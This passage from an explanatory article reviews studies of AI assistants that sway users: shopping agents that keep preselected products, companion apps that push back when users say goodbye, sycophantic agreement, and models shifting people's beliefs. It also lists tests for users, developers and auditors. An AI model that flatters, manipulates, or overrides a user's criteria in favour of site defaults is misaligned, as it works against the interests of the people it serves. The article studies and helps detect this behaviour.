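On average, more reasoning made agents less likely to accept the preselected product but slightly more likely to follow the label, though the effects varied widely between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent, so the default essentially no longer affected its choice. GPT-5.4-mini followed the label more often when it reasoned, 99 percent of the time compared with 91 percent.

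The researchers describe the agents as highly susceptible, but the user in the experiment expressed no preference and only asked the agent to select its "preferred product" in each category. If an agent has no other information about two cartons of milk, the one that satisfies more customers is a sensible choice, much as Levy says it is rational to listen to a recommendation. Taking the preselected carton also can't conflict with a preference the user never expressed. A better test would give the agent a goal, such as buying the cheapest milk, preselect a more expensive carton, and count how often the agent buys it.

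If agents fail that test, their users may be worse off than shoppers who face the same nudge themselves. A shopper who sees a ticked box for delivery insurance can untick it, but a user who sends an assistant to buy a jacket may never see the page, so she wouldn't know about the insurance even if the shop disclosed it clearly. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that websites label such features in a form agents can read, and that agents check important purchases against the user's criteria before completing them.

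### Signs to look for

A user can watch for an assistant that raises something new whenever she tries to leave, recommends a brand she didn't ask about, or agrees with whatever she says. She can test whether it agrees too readily by describing a quarrel with her sister from her own side in one conversation and from her sister's side in another. If the assistant says each of them is completely right, its agreement is little evidence that she is right. Before she sends a message it has written, she can consider whether she would say it in person. When it shops for her, she can ask what it rejected and why.

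Developers can look for problems that individual users can't see. They could ask people to rate advice again a week later, to find advice they liked at first but came to regret. They should report results separately for users in distress, since an average can hide the few people a model has learned to target. They can also check whether their preference model favours answers that take decisions away from people.

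An auditor could say goodbye to an assistant 200 times and read the replies, as De Freitas did with the companion apps. She could also give a shopping agent the same request repeatedly, changing which product the website preselects each time. If the agent's purchases change with the preselected product, it isn't choosing by the user's criteria. She should test the finished product as well as the underlying model, because the company that built the product may have added instructions.

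### Whether users got what they wanted

None of these studies measured whether the assistant left people closer to their own goals, and most covered only a few models.

| Study | Models | Who used them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Six companion apps and a chatbot built on GPT-4 | GPT-4o in the apps, people in the experiments | Time spent and messages sent after a goodbye |
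| Sharma and colleagues | Claude, mainly Sonnet 4.5 | Ordinary users | Signs of distorted beliefs, judgements and actions |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 10,101 people | Beliefs and commitments |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,035 people, then 115 | Beliefs |
| Yue and colleagues | 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-4o | Tactics and resistance |
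| Halimeh and colleagues | Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Nobody, as every agent got the same request | Products bought |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models that none of the studies in the table covers. The rates for these models could be higher or lower, so anyone choosing an assistant today needs tests of the current models.

A change in belief can be good or bad for the person. Someone who becomes keener on investing may have fallen for a sales pitch, or she may have had too much cash in a current account for years. Staying in a chat for another minute could be a nuisance or a comfort. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people what they want before they use an assistant, then count how many get it, as an employer could do with a savings default.

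Such a study might recruit people with varied and sometimes conflicting goals and randomly give half of them an assistant for three months. It would have to allow for the assistant changing the goals themselves. Suppose 30 percent of the people with an assistant gave up their original goal, compared with 10 percent of the others. The researchers would then need to ask them why and, with their permission, read the conversations to find out whether the assistant had helped them see that the goal was poor or had talked them out of something they still cared about.
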